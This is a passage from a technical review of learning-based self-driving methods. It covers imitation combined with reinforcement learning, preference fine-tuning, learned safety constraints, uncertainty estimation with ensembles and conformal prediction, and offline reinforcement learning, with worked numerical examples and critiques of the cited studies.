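Because imitation already teaches normal driving, the reward can be simple. It is zero while the car stays more than a metre from other objects and from the road edge, and falls further below zero as the car gets closer. At 0.4 metres from another vehicle, for example, it is −0.6. The car gets no reward for progress, comfort or obeying traffic rules.

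The researchers also trained a model to predict which segments would lead to a collision or near miss if one of Waymo's planners drove them again, and used it to sort the segments by difficulty. The table gives the percentage of segments in which each policy collided or left the road, after training on the hardest tenth of the data. The "closed-loop imitation" policy learned in the simulator from a second network trained to distinguish its driving from a human's.

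| Policy | Hardest 1% | Hardest 10% | Hardest 50% | All | Distance covered, relative to the human |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Behaviour cloning | 5.79 | 3.45 | 2.71 | 3.64 | 98% |
| Closed-loop imitation | 4.21 | 2.57 | 2.20 | 2.45 | 97% |
| Reinforcement learning only | 4.33 | 4.11 | 3.66 | 5.60 | 71% |
| Combined | 2.59 | 2.01 | 1.76 | 2.81 | 88% |

(The "All" segments come from a different period, so that column isn't an average of the others.)

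On the hardest segments, the combined policy failed 38% less often than closed-loop imitation and 55% less often than behaviour cloning. On the full range of driving, it failed slightly more often than closed-loop imitation, but the difference is within the variation between training runs. As the researchers expected, its advantage was in rare, difficult situations.

The combined policy also covered 12% less distance than the human, and a car that travels less far has fewer chances to crash. Lu and colleagues found that a small reward for progress recovered much of the distance without a major loss of safety. Replayed traffic also complicates the comparison. In a sample of 40 failures of the combined policy, 15 were collisions in which a replayed vehicle ran into the car because the car wasn't where the human had been, compared with 6 out of 40 for closed-loop imitation.

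The reward brings back the hand-made design choices that imitation was supposed to avoid. Someone had to choose the one-metre margins, the balance between collisions and leaving the road, and the weight w, and the results depended on these choices. Because the reward is a penalty, it also has the weaknesses described earlier. Lu and colleagues suggest replacing it with an explicit constraint in future work.

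### Larger models and longer routes

Researchers have since applied the same idea to much larger models that drive from camera images. In *CLEAR*, Shi, Cai and colleagues (2026) started with a vision-language-action model, which uses a language model to turn images and instructions into a planned path. They first trained it by imitation on about 3.1 million examples. They then left it unchanged and used reinforcement learning to train a small additional network to adjust the path and speed. The reinforcement learning used 64 copies of the CARLA simulator and 100 million samples, and took about six days.

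The imitation-trained model failed on all 36 CARLA routes of one to two kilometres. With the adjustments, it succeeded on 25% of them, and the average share of the route completed rose from 21% to 47%. The improvement was much smaller on 220 routes of about 150 metres, where SimLingo, the imitation-trained model that CLEAR is based on, succeeded on 67.3% and the version of CLEAR with the same underlying language model on 68.2%.

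The contrast fits the theory of compounding errors, since a longer route gives the car more chances to make a mistake and more time for the mistake to have consequences. But length isn't the only difference, because each longer route also contains 5 to 21 dangerous situations, compared with one on each short route. On the short routes, reinforcement learning raised the score for giving way from 53% to 69% but lowered the score for responding to traffic signs from 83% to 68%. Training with a reward can therefore undo habits that the policy learned from demonstrations.

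The reward has to reflect what happens when the car follows its plans. In *Beyond the Benchmark* (2026), researchers adapted a published planner to a different vehicle and tested it on 180 difficult events. The original planner succeeded in 82.2% of them. After more imitation training on data from the new vehicle, the researchers tried two kinds of reinforcement learning. The first scored each planned path on its own, and closed-loop success was 78.1%, lower than the original planner's. A small offset in the path barely affects the score of one plan, but the car repeats it every time it replans. The second moved the simulated car along its plans during training, and success rose to 95.2%.

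Imitation was still essential. When the researchers skipped the extra imitation stage, the second kind of reinforcement learning reached only 84.8%, and the car stalled in 14.1% of events.

### Learning from preferences

Sometimes it is easier to say which of two paths is better than to write a reward. Preference fine-tuning trains the policy on such comparisons. *DriveDPO* (2025) uses direct preference optimisation (DPO), a method developed for language models. For each scene, the policy proposes several paths. A scoring function ranks them by their similarity to the human's path and by rule-based safety checks, as *Post-Training in End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026), a survey, explains. The best path becomes the preferred one, a_w, and the worst becomes the rejected one, a_l. Training then minimises

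−log σ( β [ log(π(a_w) / π_ref(a_w)) − log(π(a_l) / π_ref(a_l)) ] )

where π_ref is the policy before fine-tuning, σ is a function that squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1, and β sets the strength of the preference. Suppose β is 1 and the original policy gives both paths a probability of 0.2, so the loss starts at 0.69. If fine-tuning raises the preferred path to 0.3 and lowers the rejected one to 0.1, the loss falls to 0.29.

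This loss depends only on how likely the preferred path is relative to the rejected one. If the preferred path's probability falls to 0.1 and the rejected path's to 0.01, the loss is lower, at 0.10, although the policy is now half as likely to choose the better path. And if every proposed path hits a pedestrian, the least bad one still counts as preferred. A policy can therefore learn from preferences to choose well among reasonable options, but preferences don't set a minimum standard of safety.

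*VL-DPO* (2026) uses a vision-language model to generate the comparisons, which saves human labour. The researchers first fine-tuned a motion-prediction model on the paths that people had rated highest, then added the generated preferences. They report more efficient and human-like paths where the earlier versions were overcautious. That is useful for traffic flow, but it isn't evidence of fewer crashes. According to the survey, preference methods depend on informative pairs that match what people really prefer. Ren and colleagues avoided pairs because the car had never carried out most of its proposed plans, so nobody knew how they would have ended. They could infer from a takeover only that the path the car had followed was probably undesirable.

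### Getting the constraint from demonstrations

A car can also learn its safety constraint from demonstrations, instead of relying on a designer to define what is dangerous. Inverse constrained learning infers the constraint from what people avoid. For example, if drivers in a hurry still never pass within a metre of a cyclist, there is probably a rule against it.

Geng, Li and colleagues (2025), in *DRIVE*, learn a cost φ(s, s′) for moving from state s to state s′, and assume that human drivers make each move with a probability proportional to

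e^(−φ(s, s′))

Moves that humans often make have a low φ. A planner then minimises travel time, subject to fixed limits on speed, acceleration and following distance, and to the learned requirement that φ never exceeds 0.05. Since e^(−0.05) is about 0.95, the planner may make only moves that are at least 95% as likely as a move with φ = 0.

The researchers trained and tested the method on recordings of real traffic filmed by drones at junctions, roundabouts and highways. It succeeded in 86% of cases and never violated the learned constraint. The lack of violations is weak evidence of safety, because the planner enforces the same constraint that the test checks. To find out whether the constraint is right, the researchers would have to compare it with an independent measure, such as collisions.

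The published derivation also wrongly treats the term that makes the probabilities add up to 1 as a constant. If that term were constant, the best fit would be φ = 0 everywhere, which forbids nothing, so any useful constraint must depend on parts of the training that the formula leaves out. More generally, a constraint based on common driving behaviour can forbid a rare but necessary emergency swerve, and can permit tailgating if enough drivers do it.

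Seo and colleagues avoid the last problem by using two separate sets of demonstrations. One is safe but possibly slow, and the other performs well but may be dangerous. Their method, DexDICE, looks for a policy whose occupancy measure d (its share of time on each state and action) is as close as possible to that of the high-performing drivers, d_P:

minimise D_KL(d ‖ d_P)

subject to d(s, a) = 0 wherever d_S(s, a) = 0

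D_KL is the KL divergence between the two distributions, and d_S is the occupancy measure of the safe drivers. The safe demonstrations therefore determine what the policy may do but not how often, so if cautious drivers occasionally use the faster lane, the policy can use it all the time.

A classifier estimates which actions are safe. Its threshold rejects about 1% of the safe demonstrations. Training also uses a larger set of unlabelled recordings, which show how the environment responds to other actions.

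The tests included nine driving tasks in the MetaDrive simulator, each with ten demonstrations of each kind. DexDICE kept its average cost within the limit on seven tasks and averaged a return of 0.50, on a scale from 0 to 1. Plain cloning of the high-performing drivers scored 0.76 but met the limit on only one task. Three other methods met the limit on all nine tasks but scored 0.33 or less.

Seo and colleagues also tested DexDICE on a real wheeled robot, not a car. A person drove the robot past two obstacles with a joystick, ten times quickly and ten times cautiously, alongside other recorded runs. DexDICE reached the goal in all ten trials, in 17 seconds on average, and never came too close to an obstacle. A policy trained to imitate the cautious runs reached it in eight trials and took 36 seconds. Ten successes are still consistent with a failure rate of up to 26%.

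An ideal version of the method provably avoids the unsafe region with high probability, provided that everything in the safe demonstrations really is safe. The trained policy falls short of this ideal because it gives every possible action some probability, including those outside the permitted set. Checking each action while driving reduces the problem, but in some states there may be no permitted action to switch to. Another limitation is that the policy can learn little from the fast drivers if they never do anything that the safe drivers do.

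### Can an imitator drive better than people?

A perfect copy has an error rate of zero, so in Ross and Bagnell's bound its cost is at most J(π*), the cost of the drivers it copies. Foster and colleagues emphasise that the theory doesn't assume those drivers are good. If they speed, follow too closely or react late, a perfect copy does the same. It also obeys traffic rules only as reliably as they do. The combined policy of Lu and colleagues, which wasn't rewarded for obeying traffic rules, sometimes crashed after running a red light.

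A car that imitates human drivers might be somewhat safer than the average driver, because a computer doesn't get drunk or tired and a company can leave the worst driving out of its training data. Britain's legal standard of a "careful and competent" driver also suggests copying a selected group. But selecting careful drivers makes near-crashes even rarer in the data, so the policy has fewer examples of how to respond to danger. Detecting when a scene is unfamiliar would help the car decide when not to rely on imitation.

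The experiments offer limited evidence that policies can surpass their demonstrations. Ren and colleagues' policy did better when it learned to act earlier than the human drivers had. DexDICE's robot combined the speed of one set of demonstrations with the safety of the other. The first gain came from scoring alternative paths and the second from separating safe from fast driving, both of which go beyond copying. Offline reinforcement learning goes further by adding a reward.

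None of these studies shows a lower crash rate than human drivers have. The combined policy of Lu and colleagues failed in 2.81% of ordinary ten-second segments, or about once every six minutes. Assuming an average speed of 30 miles per hour, American drivers go nearly 17,000 hours between police-reported crashes. The two figures aren't directly comparable, since the simulated failures include light scrapes, leaving the road and collisions caused by replayed traffic. The policy was also a 2022 research system without the safeguards of a complete vehicle. Even if only one failure in a thousand were a real crash, though, it would still crash about every 100 hours.

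## Can a car drive more safely by estimating what it does not know?

A learned policy outputs an action in every scene, including scenes unlike anything in its training. *Tactical Decision-Making in Autonomous Driving by Reinforcement Learning with Uncertainty Estimation* (Hoel, Wolff and Laine, 2020) gives the example of a policy trained on one-way highways that meets oncoming traffic. It would still choose an action, with no warning that the choice was little better than a guess. If the car could estimate how reliable each decision was, it could slow down or switch to a simpler system when reliability was low.

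### Two kinds of uncertainty

Aleatoric uncertainty is randomness in the world itself. In *Ensemble Quantile Networks*, Hoel, Wolff and Laine (2021) study a junction where obstructions hide part of the crossing road. No amount of training can reveal whether a car is about to appear, so the right response is to allow for one, for example by approaching slowly enough to stop.

Epistemic uncertainty comes from a lack of knowledge. In the same study, the policy trained only with crossing traffic that drove at up to 15 metres per second. When a car approached at 23 metres per second, the policy had no training data for assessing the gap. More data would help, so engineers should add such cases to the training. Until then, the car should rely less on the policy and more on a fallback that doesn't depend on what the policy learned.

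A car responds badly if it does not distinguish unfamiliar situations from familiar ones that are unpredictable. If it treats every blind junction as unfamiliar, it will keep handing over control in situations it has trained on thousands of times. If it treats an unfamiliar situation as merely unpredictable, it will act on probabilities it has no basis for calculating.

### Ensembles, dropout and Bayesian methods

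Bayesian methods consider many possible sets of network weights θ instead of one. Given training data D, the probability of each set is

p(θ | D) ∝ p(D | θ) p(θ)

where p(θ) is its probability before training and p(D | θ) is how well it explains the data. If all the probable weights lead to the same prediction, epistemic uncertainty is low. No one can calculate this exactly for a large network, so researchers approximate it.

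The most common approximation is an ensemble. Researchers train several networks from different random starting weights, often on different random samples of the data, and measure how much their predictions differ. Dropout needs only one network. Researchers run it several times, switching off a random part each time, and measure how much the predictions vary. *Can Autonomous Vehicles Identify, Recover From, and Adapt to Distribution Shifts?* (Filos, Tigas and colleagues, 2020) used ensembles for its main method and also tried dropout.

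To estimate aleatoric uncertainty as well, each critic in an ensemble can predict the whole range of possible returns instead of only the average. The two kinds then add up:

total variance = average variance within each critic's prediction + variance between the critics' averages

Suppose the reward is 10 for crossing a junction safely and −10 for a collision. If every critic predicts a 90% chance of crossing safely, each prediction has an average of 8 and a variance of 36. The variance between the predictions is 0, so all of the uncertainty is aleatoric. If half the critics predict a 100% chance of a safe crossing and half predict a 100% chance of a collision, the variance within each prediction is 0 and the variance between them is 100, so all of the uncertainty is epistemic.

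An ensemble works only if its members disagree about unfamiliar situations, and nothing in ordinary training ensures this. Osband, Aslanides and Cassirer (2018), in *Randomized Prior Functions for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, point out that training on different samples produces only uncertainty that comes from the observed data. Their remedy is to give each member k a second network, p_k, with random weights that never change:

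Q_k = f_k + βp_k

Training adjusts only f_k, and β scales the random part, p_k. Where data are plentiful, f_k learns to compensate for p_k, and the members agree. Elsewhere nothing corrects the random parts, so the members' predictions tend to differ.

### From an estimate to an action

Suppose three critics score pulling into a gap at 10, 9 and −7, and all three score waiting at 3. There are several ways to combine their scores.

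| Rule | Gap | Waiting | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 4 | 3 | gap |
| Mean minus one standard deviation | −3.8 | 3 | wait |
| Lowest score | −7 | 3 | wait |

The critics' scores for the gap differ from their mean by 6, 5 and −11, so their standard deviation is √(182/3) = 7.8. This spread is so large that subtracting even 0.13 standard deviations from the mean makes waiting the better choice.

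Subtracting the standard deviation can also be too cautious, because it penalises disagreement about how good an action is as much as disagreement about whether it is safe. If the critics scored the gap at 4, 4 and 31, all three would rate it above waiting. But the mean minus one standard deviation is 0.3, so the car would wait. Using the lowest score avoids this problem but lets one badly trained critic override all the others.

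A pessimistic score still selects one of the policy's own actions. The car can instead switch to a separate fallback when disagreement passes a threshold. *Continuous improvement of self-driving cars using dynamic confidence-aware reinforcement learning* (Cao, Jiang and colleagues, 2023) describes a version of this. A conventional baseline policy drives the car, and the learned policy takes over only where it is confidently better. Suppose the baseline scores 3, and the learned policy's score is the mean of its critics' scores minus one standard deviation. If the critics give 10, 9 and −7, the learned policy scores −3.8 and the baseline keeps control. If further driving brings those scores to 5, 6 and 7, the learned policy scores 5.2 and takes over. The car can therefore improve with experience without giving up a working system, if the confidence estimate is right.

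### The early driving studies

Filos and colleagues applied ensembles to imitation in a method called robust imitative planning. Each network in the ensemble estimates how likely a human expert would be to drive a proposed path. The planner then chooses the path with the highest average score, or the path whose lowest score is highest, while also aiming for the destination.

The networks learned from demonstrations in one CARLA town and then drove on kinds of road that the town did not have. The table shows the percentage of runs in which the car arrived without an infraction.

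| How the planner scored a path | Unusual turns | Hills | Roundabouts |
|---|---|---|---|
| One network | 74% | 70% | 20% |
| Ensemble, highest score | 69% | 75% | 6% |
| Ensemble, average score | 84% | 98% | 38% |
| Ensemble, lowest score | 87% | 88% | 42% |

The gain came from how the planner combined the ensemble's scores, since on two of the three tasks, using the highest score was worse than using a single network. Using the average did nearly as well as using the lowest score, probably because it averages logarithms, which lets one very low probability outweigh two high ones. If three networks give a path probabilities of 0.5, 0.5 and 0.0001, averaging the logarithms is equivalent to a probability of about 0.03. The planner would therefore choose a path that all three rate at 0.1 instead, although that path's ordinary average is lower.

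Even the best version failed on more than half of the roundabout runs, so Filos and colleagues added a handover. Disagreement within their ensemble was a useful warning four seconds before a crash, but a single network's own score was not. When disagreement passed a threshold, an expert (here, CARLA's autopilot) took over, and the car learned from the demonstration. Success rose with the number of demonstrations, but the researchers warn that a network updated this way can forget what it learned earlier. Four seconds is also very little time for a person to take over if they aren't watching the road.

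Hoel and colleagues tested a fallback for a simulated lorry on a three-lane highway. They used an ensemble of ten critics with random priors, and measured the critics' disagreement about each action as the standard deviation of their estimates divided by the mean. Disagreement settled at about 0.01 in familiar traffic, so they set the threshold at 0.02. The lorry could not choose any action with disagreement above the threshold, and if no action was left, it stayed in its lane and braked at 4 metres per second squared.

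In one test, a car had stopped 300 metres ahead of the lorry. No vehicle in training had driven slower than 15 metres per second. An ordinary policy braked too late and crashed. The ensemble's average score also favoured carrying on at first, but disagreement among its members passed the threshold as soon as the stopped car came within the 200-metre sensor range, and the lorry braked in time. In another test, a car approached from behind in the next lane at 55 metres per second. The ordinary policy pulled out in front of it and crashed, while the ensemble waited for it to pass. These tests illustrate the method but do not measure how often it works.

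The 2021 junction study measured collision rates. Its policy controlled a 12-metre lorry that had to give way to dense crossing traffic. When the estimated variance passed a limit, the lorry stopped before the junction if it still could.

| Limit on standard deviation | Collisions | Average crossing time |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.9% | 32 s |
| Aleatoric 2.0 | 0.5% | 38 s |
| Aleatoric 1.5 | 0.3% | 47 s |
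| Aleatoric 1.0 | 0.0% | 71 s |
| Aleatoric 1.5 and epistemic 1.0 | 0.0% | 49 s |

Tightening the aleatoric limit from 1.5 to 1.0 removed the remaining collisions but added 24 seconds to each crossing. Adding an epistemic limit instead also removed them, and added only about two seconds. To explain a similar result in the same study, Hoel and colleagues suggest that some dangerous situations are rare even in familiar traffic, so the policy remains unsure about them. The collision counts are small, though, because 0.3% is three collisions in the 1,000 test runs of each policy.

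Training the policy to give more weight to bad outcomes also helped with aleatoric uncertainty. In sparse traffic, a policy trained to maximise its average return drove through the blind junction at full speed and crashed in 10.8% of runs. A policy trained to maximise the average of its worst half of outcomes (a form of conditional value at risk) slowed down first and crashed in 0.1%, but it took 24 seconds to cross instead of 16.

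### Adjusting a safety filter to the policy's confidence

A threshold produces an all-or-nothing response. In *A Risk-Sensitive and Uncertainty-Aware Decision-Making and Control Framework*, Li, Yu and colleagues (2026) object that this approach depends on the scenario and is sensitive to how the designer sets the threshold. Their system instead varies how strict a safety filter is.

Five critics with random priors each predict a range of returns, and the policy learns to maximise the average of the worst quarter. The spread of outcomes within that quarter measures aleatoric uncertainty, and the critics' disagreement about its average measures epistemic uncertainty. The system adds the two variances and takes the square root to get a total, σ. A control barrier function, which limits how fast the safety margin h can shrink, then checks each action. Leaving out a learned correction for modelling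 errors, the rule is

change in h ≥ −αh − δ(σ)

The allowance δ is positive when σ is below its 95th percentile, so the car may use up its margin faster in the great majority of decisions. Above that level, δ is negative and the filter is stricter than usual. Beyond the 97.5th percentile, the filter tightens twice as fast.

The researchers tested the system in highway-env at a junction without traffic lights. The table gives results for left turns in traffic denser than in training. A violation is a collision or a breach of a traffic rule, and a run is frozen if the car makes too little progress before time runs out.

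| Method | Arrived | Frozen | Violation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adjustable filter | 86.3% | 5.8% | 7.9% |
| Same policy, no filter | 83.3% | 1.2% | 15.5% |
| Fixed filter | 8.5% | 88.1% | 3.4% |
| Recovery policy above a risk threshold | 36.9% | 47.3% | 15.8% |
| Lagrangian method | 67.8% | 9.4% | 23.1% |

The adjustable filter halved the unfiltered policy's violations, with a modest increase in runs in which the car froze. The fixed filter had even fewer violations, but mainly because the car hardly moved.

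However, the comparison doesn't show that estimating uncertainty caused the improvement. Li and colleagues chose the fixed filter's settings to minimise violations, and the adjustable filter is looser than that in most decisions. A fixed filter with slightly looser settings might also have prevented freezing, but they didn't test one. Loosening the filter also weakens the guarantee, because a positive δ lets the margin h fall below zero. The margin includes a buffer, so a small shortfall isn't a collision, but the buffer is then the car's only protection. The system takes about 22 milliseconds per decision, which is fast enough for a car. Using seven or ten critics instead of five brought no consistent improvement.

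### Planning for several possible manoeuvres

A planner can also handle aleatoric uncertainty by considering what each driver might do. Li, Liu and Chen (2026), in *Hierarchical Decision-Making under Uncertainty*, model every other vehicle with a decision process that gives probabilities for manoeuvres such as changing lane or accelerating. Random error in the vehicle's position is added on top. The planner discards the least likely manoeuvres, and for each one that remains it applies a chance constraint, a limit ε on the probability of getting too close. With normally distributed errors, this becomes an ordinary minimum gap:

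gap ≥ d_safe + z√Q

Q is the variance of the predicted position, and z depends on the risk limit ε. In the study's urban test, d_safe was 6 metres. With a variance of 0.9 square metres, a 5% risk limit (z = 1.64) requires 7.6 metres, and a 0.1% limit (z = 3.09) requires 8.9 metres. A lower risk limit made the car change lanes earlier, when it had more room.

In a highway test, the test car moved out to overtake just as another car accelerated towards it from behind. With the new planner, the test car sped up to keep its distance, then returned to its lane and let the other car pass. With a rule-based planner, it kept overtaking, so the other driver had to brake sharply. The test car covered about 1,400 metres in 45 seconds with the new planner and about 1,250 with the rule-based one. But this was a single scenario, and the researchers set the manoeuvre probabilities themselves.

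A real car would have to estimate those probabilities, and the planner cannot detect errors in them. The chance constraint also doesn't cover discarded manoeuvres. The urban test discarded every manoeuvre with a probability below 20%, so a 15% chance of another driver cutting in would not have affected the plan.

### Does the uncertainty affect the decision?

Much of what a car is unsure about makes no difference to how it should drive. It may be unable to identify an object on the far pavement, but slowing down gains nothing if its path would be the same whatever the object is. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) build a system on this idea in *Not All Uncertainty Matters*. The car plans with its own small models and can query a large vision-language model on a remote server, though each query takes time.

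To decide whether to ask, the system generates several versions of the scene that fit what the sensors detected, and plans a path through each. If J₀ is the cost of the best plan for the cautious picture the car starts with, and J is the cost of the best plan for one of the sampled scenes, the expected planning gain is

E[(J₀ − J) / J₀]

Suppose the car plans to swerve widely around an unclear obstacle, at a cost of 10. In half of the sampled scenes, the obstacle is further from the car's path and the cost is 6, a 40% reduction. In the other half, the cost is still 10. The expected gain is 0.5 × 40% = 20%. For the object on the pavement, the gain is zero. The car asks for help only if the gain outweighs the cost and delay of asking, and the answer should arrive in time.

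On a 110-metre CARLA route with four unfamiliar objects, the system requested help twice and finished in 22.4 seconds, while a version that requested help every five seconds did so four times and took 24.1 seconds. At a junction with an unfamiliar moving vehicle, the system finished in 17.3 seconds, compared with 23.4 for the fixed-interval version, because it requested help when overtaking became possible. A planner that never requested help always failed at the junction because it avoided every unfamiliar object by a wide margin, which left it no way through.

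The measure suits efficiency better than safety. If a sampled scene is more dangerous than the car's initial estimate, the best plan has a higher cost, so J is above J₀ and the gain is negative. The chance of discovering a hidden danger therefore lowers the estimated value of asking for help. A fuller measure would compare the outcomes of the old and new plans in the more dangerous scene. The sampled scenes also contain only objects that the car has detected in some form.

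### Conformal prediction

The same spread in an ensemble's predictions can correspond to different probabilities of error. A standard deviation of 2 might precede an error in 1% of cases or in 20%. Conformal prediction turns any model's output into a range with a known chance of containing the true value. Chen and colleagues cite earlier work that applies it to the outlines of detected objects and to adaptive cruise control.

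Suppose a network predicts where another car will be in one second. Engineers take 99 predictions on cases that weren't used for training, measure how far off each was, and sort the errors. If the 90th smallest error is 1.2 metres, they draw a circle of radius 1.2 metres around the next prediction. The true position has at least a 90% chance of being inside the circle, because the new error is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the combined ranking, and 90 of those places are among the smallest 90. This works even if the network is poor, although the circle will be larger. For a 99.9% chance, the engineers need at least 999 cases.

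The argument assumes exchangeability, meaning that every ordering of the old and new cases is equally likely. Random draws from one fixed population meet this condition, but driving data often don't. Consecutive moments in the same traffic resemble each other, and a car that moves to a new city meets different drivers. Using the circles can also break the assumption, because if small circles lead the car to drive closer to other road users, they may react in ways that the 99 cases didn't include.

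Even when the assumption holds, the 90% is an average over all cases, so coverage can be much lower in snow. A limit on average cost has the same weakness. The 90% also applies to one prediction at a time. A car that makes ten predictions a second would have one miss per second on average, so a guarantee for a whole trip requires much larger circles.

### When an ensemble agrees and is wrong

No rule for combining the critics' scores can help when all the scores are wrong in the same way. For example, if the three critics had scored the dangerous gap at 10, 9 and 9, the mean minus one standard deviation would be 8.9, and the car would go.

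Critics in an ensemble often make the same mistakes because they are trained on the same data. In the Waymax experiment described earlier, a policy trained among simulated cars that always braked for it collided in 25% of runs when other traffic did not react. Critics trained among the same cars would probably all predict that other cars will stop. Random priors wouldn't prevent this, because they create disagreement where data are missing, and here the data are plentiful but misleading. The critics usually share sensors too, so anything the cameras fail to detect is missing from every critic's input.

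Measures based on one network's confidence have the same problem. The detector in Chen and colleagues' system flags an object as unfamiliar when its confidence is low, but it missed 39% of the unfamiliar objects in the test set. Its uncertainty about where objects are was more useful. On average, its location errors were larger when it reported more uncertainty, but the correlation between uncertainty and error for individual objects was only about 0.4.

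Disagreement within an ensemble is therefore most convincing as a warning that a situation is clearly different from training, such as a stopped car on a highway. Agreement is much weaker evidence that a decision is safe. Hoel and colleagues expect a real vehicle to need a separate safety layer underneath.

### When caution is dangerous

Stopping when uncertain can be dangerous, because a lorry could end up standing in the path of crossing traffic. Hoel and colleagues therefore let their lorry stop only if it could do so before the junction.

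Sudden braking also endangers the vehicles behind. The fallback in the highway study brakes at 4 metres per second squared. If a car follows the lorry at 25 metres per second with a gap of 25 metres, and its driver takes 1.5 seconds to react, the car covers 37.5 metres before it starts to brake. It will hit the lorry if it then brakes no harder than the lorry does. Training penalised the policy for making other vehicles brake hard, but the fallback is a fixed action that does not depend on what is behind.

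If a car brakes hard whenever its estimated uncertainty exceeds a threshold, false alarms can be frequent. A car that makes one decision per second and wrongly flags 0.1% of ordinary decisions will brake hard for no reason an average of 3.6 times an hour. Raising the threshold reduces false alarms but misses more real dangers. A gentler first response, such as easing off the accelerator, makes each false alarm less harmful but delays hard braking when the danger is real.

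The simulations show that caution can stop a car from making progress, but they are poor evidence of how many crashes caution would cause. The crossing cars in the junction study ignored the lorry, which exaggerates the danger of stopping in their way. Simulated drivers who always brake in time would understate the danger of stopping suddenly in front of them. Measuring the real risk would require data on how people respond to a self-driving car that hesitates.

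## Can a safe policy be learned from recorded driving alone?

Offline reinforcement learning trains only on recordings, so training endangers nobody. Because it optimises a reward, the policy can in principle drive better than the recorded drivers. Suppose one driver enters a roundabout smoothly but leaves it badly, and another does the reverse. A cloned policy learns a mixture of the two. A critic can learn that a smooth entry is worth more when a smooth exit follows, so the policy can combine them even though no recording contains both.

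The difficulty is that the critic also has to judge actions that no recorded driver took, and no new driving corrects its mistakes.

### How a critic overrates unfamiliar actions

Suppose a car approaches a junction while another vehicle crosses. The recorded drivers brake, either hard or gently. Nobody accelerates, because that would cause a collision.

| Action | In the recordings? | True return | Critic's estimate |
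|---|---|---|---|
| Brake hard | yes | 2 | 2 |
| Brake gently | yes | 4 | 4 |
| Accelerate | no | −5 | 6 |

In the recordings, less braking goes with a higher return. The critic extends this trend and predicts a return of 6 for accelerating, so a policy that picks the highest estimate accelerates. In online training, the simulated car would crash and the algorithm would lower the estimate, but in offline training the algorithm has no data that would correct it.

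The error also spreads to earlier states, because the critic learns each state's value from the value of the next one. With γ = 0.9 and no reward in between, the state one step before the junction gets a value of 0.9 × 6 = 5.4 instead of 0.9 × 4 = 3.6. The policy therefore learns to choose actions that lead to the situation in which it will crash.

Random errors cause the same problem. Suppose there are ten unrecorded actions, each with a true return of 2, and the critic's estimate for each is independently and with equal probability 3 too high or 3 too low. The chance that at least one looks better than braking gently is 1 − 0.5¹⁰, or 99.9%. A policy that picks the action with the highest estimate will therefore usually choose one whose return the critic has overestimated.

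### Conservative Q-learning

One remedy is to make the critic pessimistic. *Conservative Q-Learning for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2020) proposes a critic that learns a lower bound on the true values. If Q(s, a) is the critic's estimate for action a in state s, the method adds this term to the critic's usual loss:

α { E[log Σₐ exp Q(s, a)] − E[Q(s, a_rec)] }

Here a_rec is the action the recorded driver took, and α sets the strength of the term. The first part covers every possible action and is close to the highest estimate in that state. Minimising the whole term therefore lowers high estimates for unrecorded actions and raises estimates for recorded ones.

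If the driver at the junction braked gently, the term (leaving out α) is log(e² + e⁴ + e⁶) − 4 = 2.14. Lowering the estimate for accelerating from 6 to 0 reduces the term to 0.14. The usual loss keeps the estimates for braking close to the recorded returns, but no recorded return raises the estimate for accelerating again.

The method can't distinguish a dangerous unrecorded action from a good one, so a large α also discourages manoeuvres that would improve on the recorded drivers. *Peng's Q(λ) for Conservative Value Estimation in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Kim and Oh, 2026) reduces this excess pessimism by learning from several recorded steps at a time instead of one, which keeps the estimates closer to the value of the recorded behaviour. The method outperformed single-step methods on D4RL, a general benchmark for offline learning.

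### Staying close to recorded behaviour

Another remedy limits the policy instead of the critic:

maximise E[Q(s, a)]

subject to D(π, β) ≤ ε

where β is the recorded behaviour and D measures how far the policy π departs from it. A simple version replaces the limit with a penalty on the squared distance from the recorded action, and minimises

(a − a_rec)² − λQ(s, a)

The best action is then the recorded one plus λ/2 times the slope of the critic's estimate. If the estimated return rises by 3 for each extra metre per second squared of acceleration, and λ is 0.2, the policy accelerates by 0.3 metres per second squared more than the driver did. Unless the slope is too steep, the policy therefore stays close to the recorded action, which limits both the effect of errors in the critic and any real improvement on the driver.

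In-sample learning avoids asking the critic about unrecorded actions at all. The best-known version, implicit Q-learning, estimates the value V of a state with a lopsided loss. At a typical setting of 0.9, the loss gives nine times as much weight to recorded actions that are better than V as to those that are worse. If drivers at the junction brake hard and gently equally often, V is the solution of

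0.9 × (4 − V) = 0.1 × (V − 2)

which is 3.8. This is close to the value of the best recorded action, and accelerating never enters the calculation.

The policy then usually learns by weighted cloning, which weights each recorded action in proportion to exp((Q − V)/τ). With τ = 1, gentle braking counts e², or about 7.4, times as much as hard braking. The exponential also magnifies the critic's errors, so an action that the critic overrates by 3 counts about 20 times as much as it should. *Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning using Behavior Regularisation and Latent Feasibility Guidance* points out that the usual fix, capping the weights, stops the policy from distinguishing between actions that reach the cap. The paper's method, FOCAL, instead uses the critic's gradient to adjust the policy, while keeping its actions close to the recorded ones.

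### Planning with a learned model of traffic

The recordings can also be used to train a model that predicts what happens next, and a planner can then test actions in the model. But the planner can exploit the model's errors, just as a policy exploits a critic's. Two earlier methods, MOPO and MOReL, therefore subtract a penalty from the reward wherever the model is uncertain.

*UMBRELLA* (Diehl, Sievernich and colleagues, 2021) adapted model-based planning to traffic, where the model must also allow for what other drivers might do. If a car starts to cut in, its driver may continue or give up. A model that makes a single prediction tends to average the two and predict that the car will be halfway between lanes. UMBRELLA's model has an extra random input, z, for the other drivers' behaviour, so it can predict a different future for each value of z.

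At each step, the planner simulates many short trajectories. It draws one value of z for each trajectory and keeps it fixed, assuming that drivers don't change their style erratically. A cloned policy proposes the actions, which keeps the plans close to human driving, and the planner adds some random variation. An ensemble of models predicts the rewards, and a separate network estimates the return after the plan ends. The planner then averages the action sequences, weighting each by exp(κR), where R is its predicted return. The car carries out the first action and plans again.

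The standard planner averages predicted rewards over the ensemble. A pessimistic version, UMBRELLA-P, uses only the trajectories from the ensemble member with the lowest total return. Neither version subtracts an uncertainty penalty. Diehl and colleagues tested the approach on recorded highway traffic and on a left turn at a busy junction in CARLA. They report that it consistently outperformed both cloning and an earlier planner whose model made only one prediction.

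The weighting can make the planner too optimistic about other drivers. Suppose holding speed returns 10 if the other driver gives way and −10 if they continue, both equally likely, while easing off returns 6 in either case. Easing off is better on average (6 versus 0). But with κ = 0.5, the four weights are 148 and almost 0 for holding speed, and 20 and 20 for easing off. Holding speed therefore gets 79% of the total weight, because of the future in which the other driver gives way. Choosing the most pessimistic ensemble member doesn't remove this effect, since each member also simulates lucky futures.

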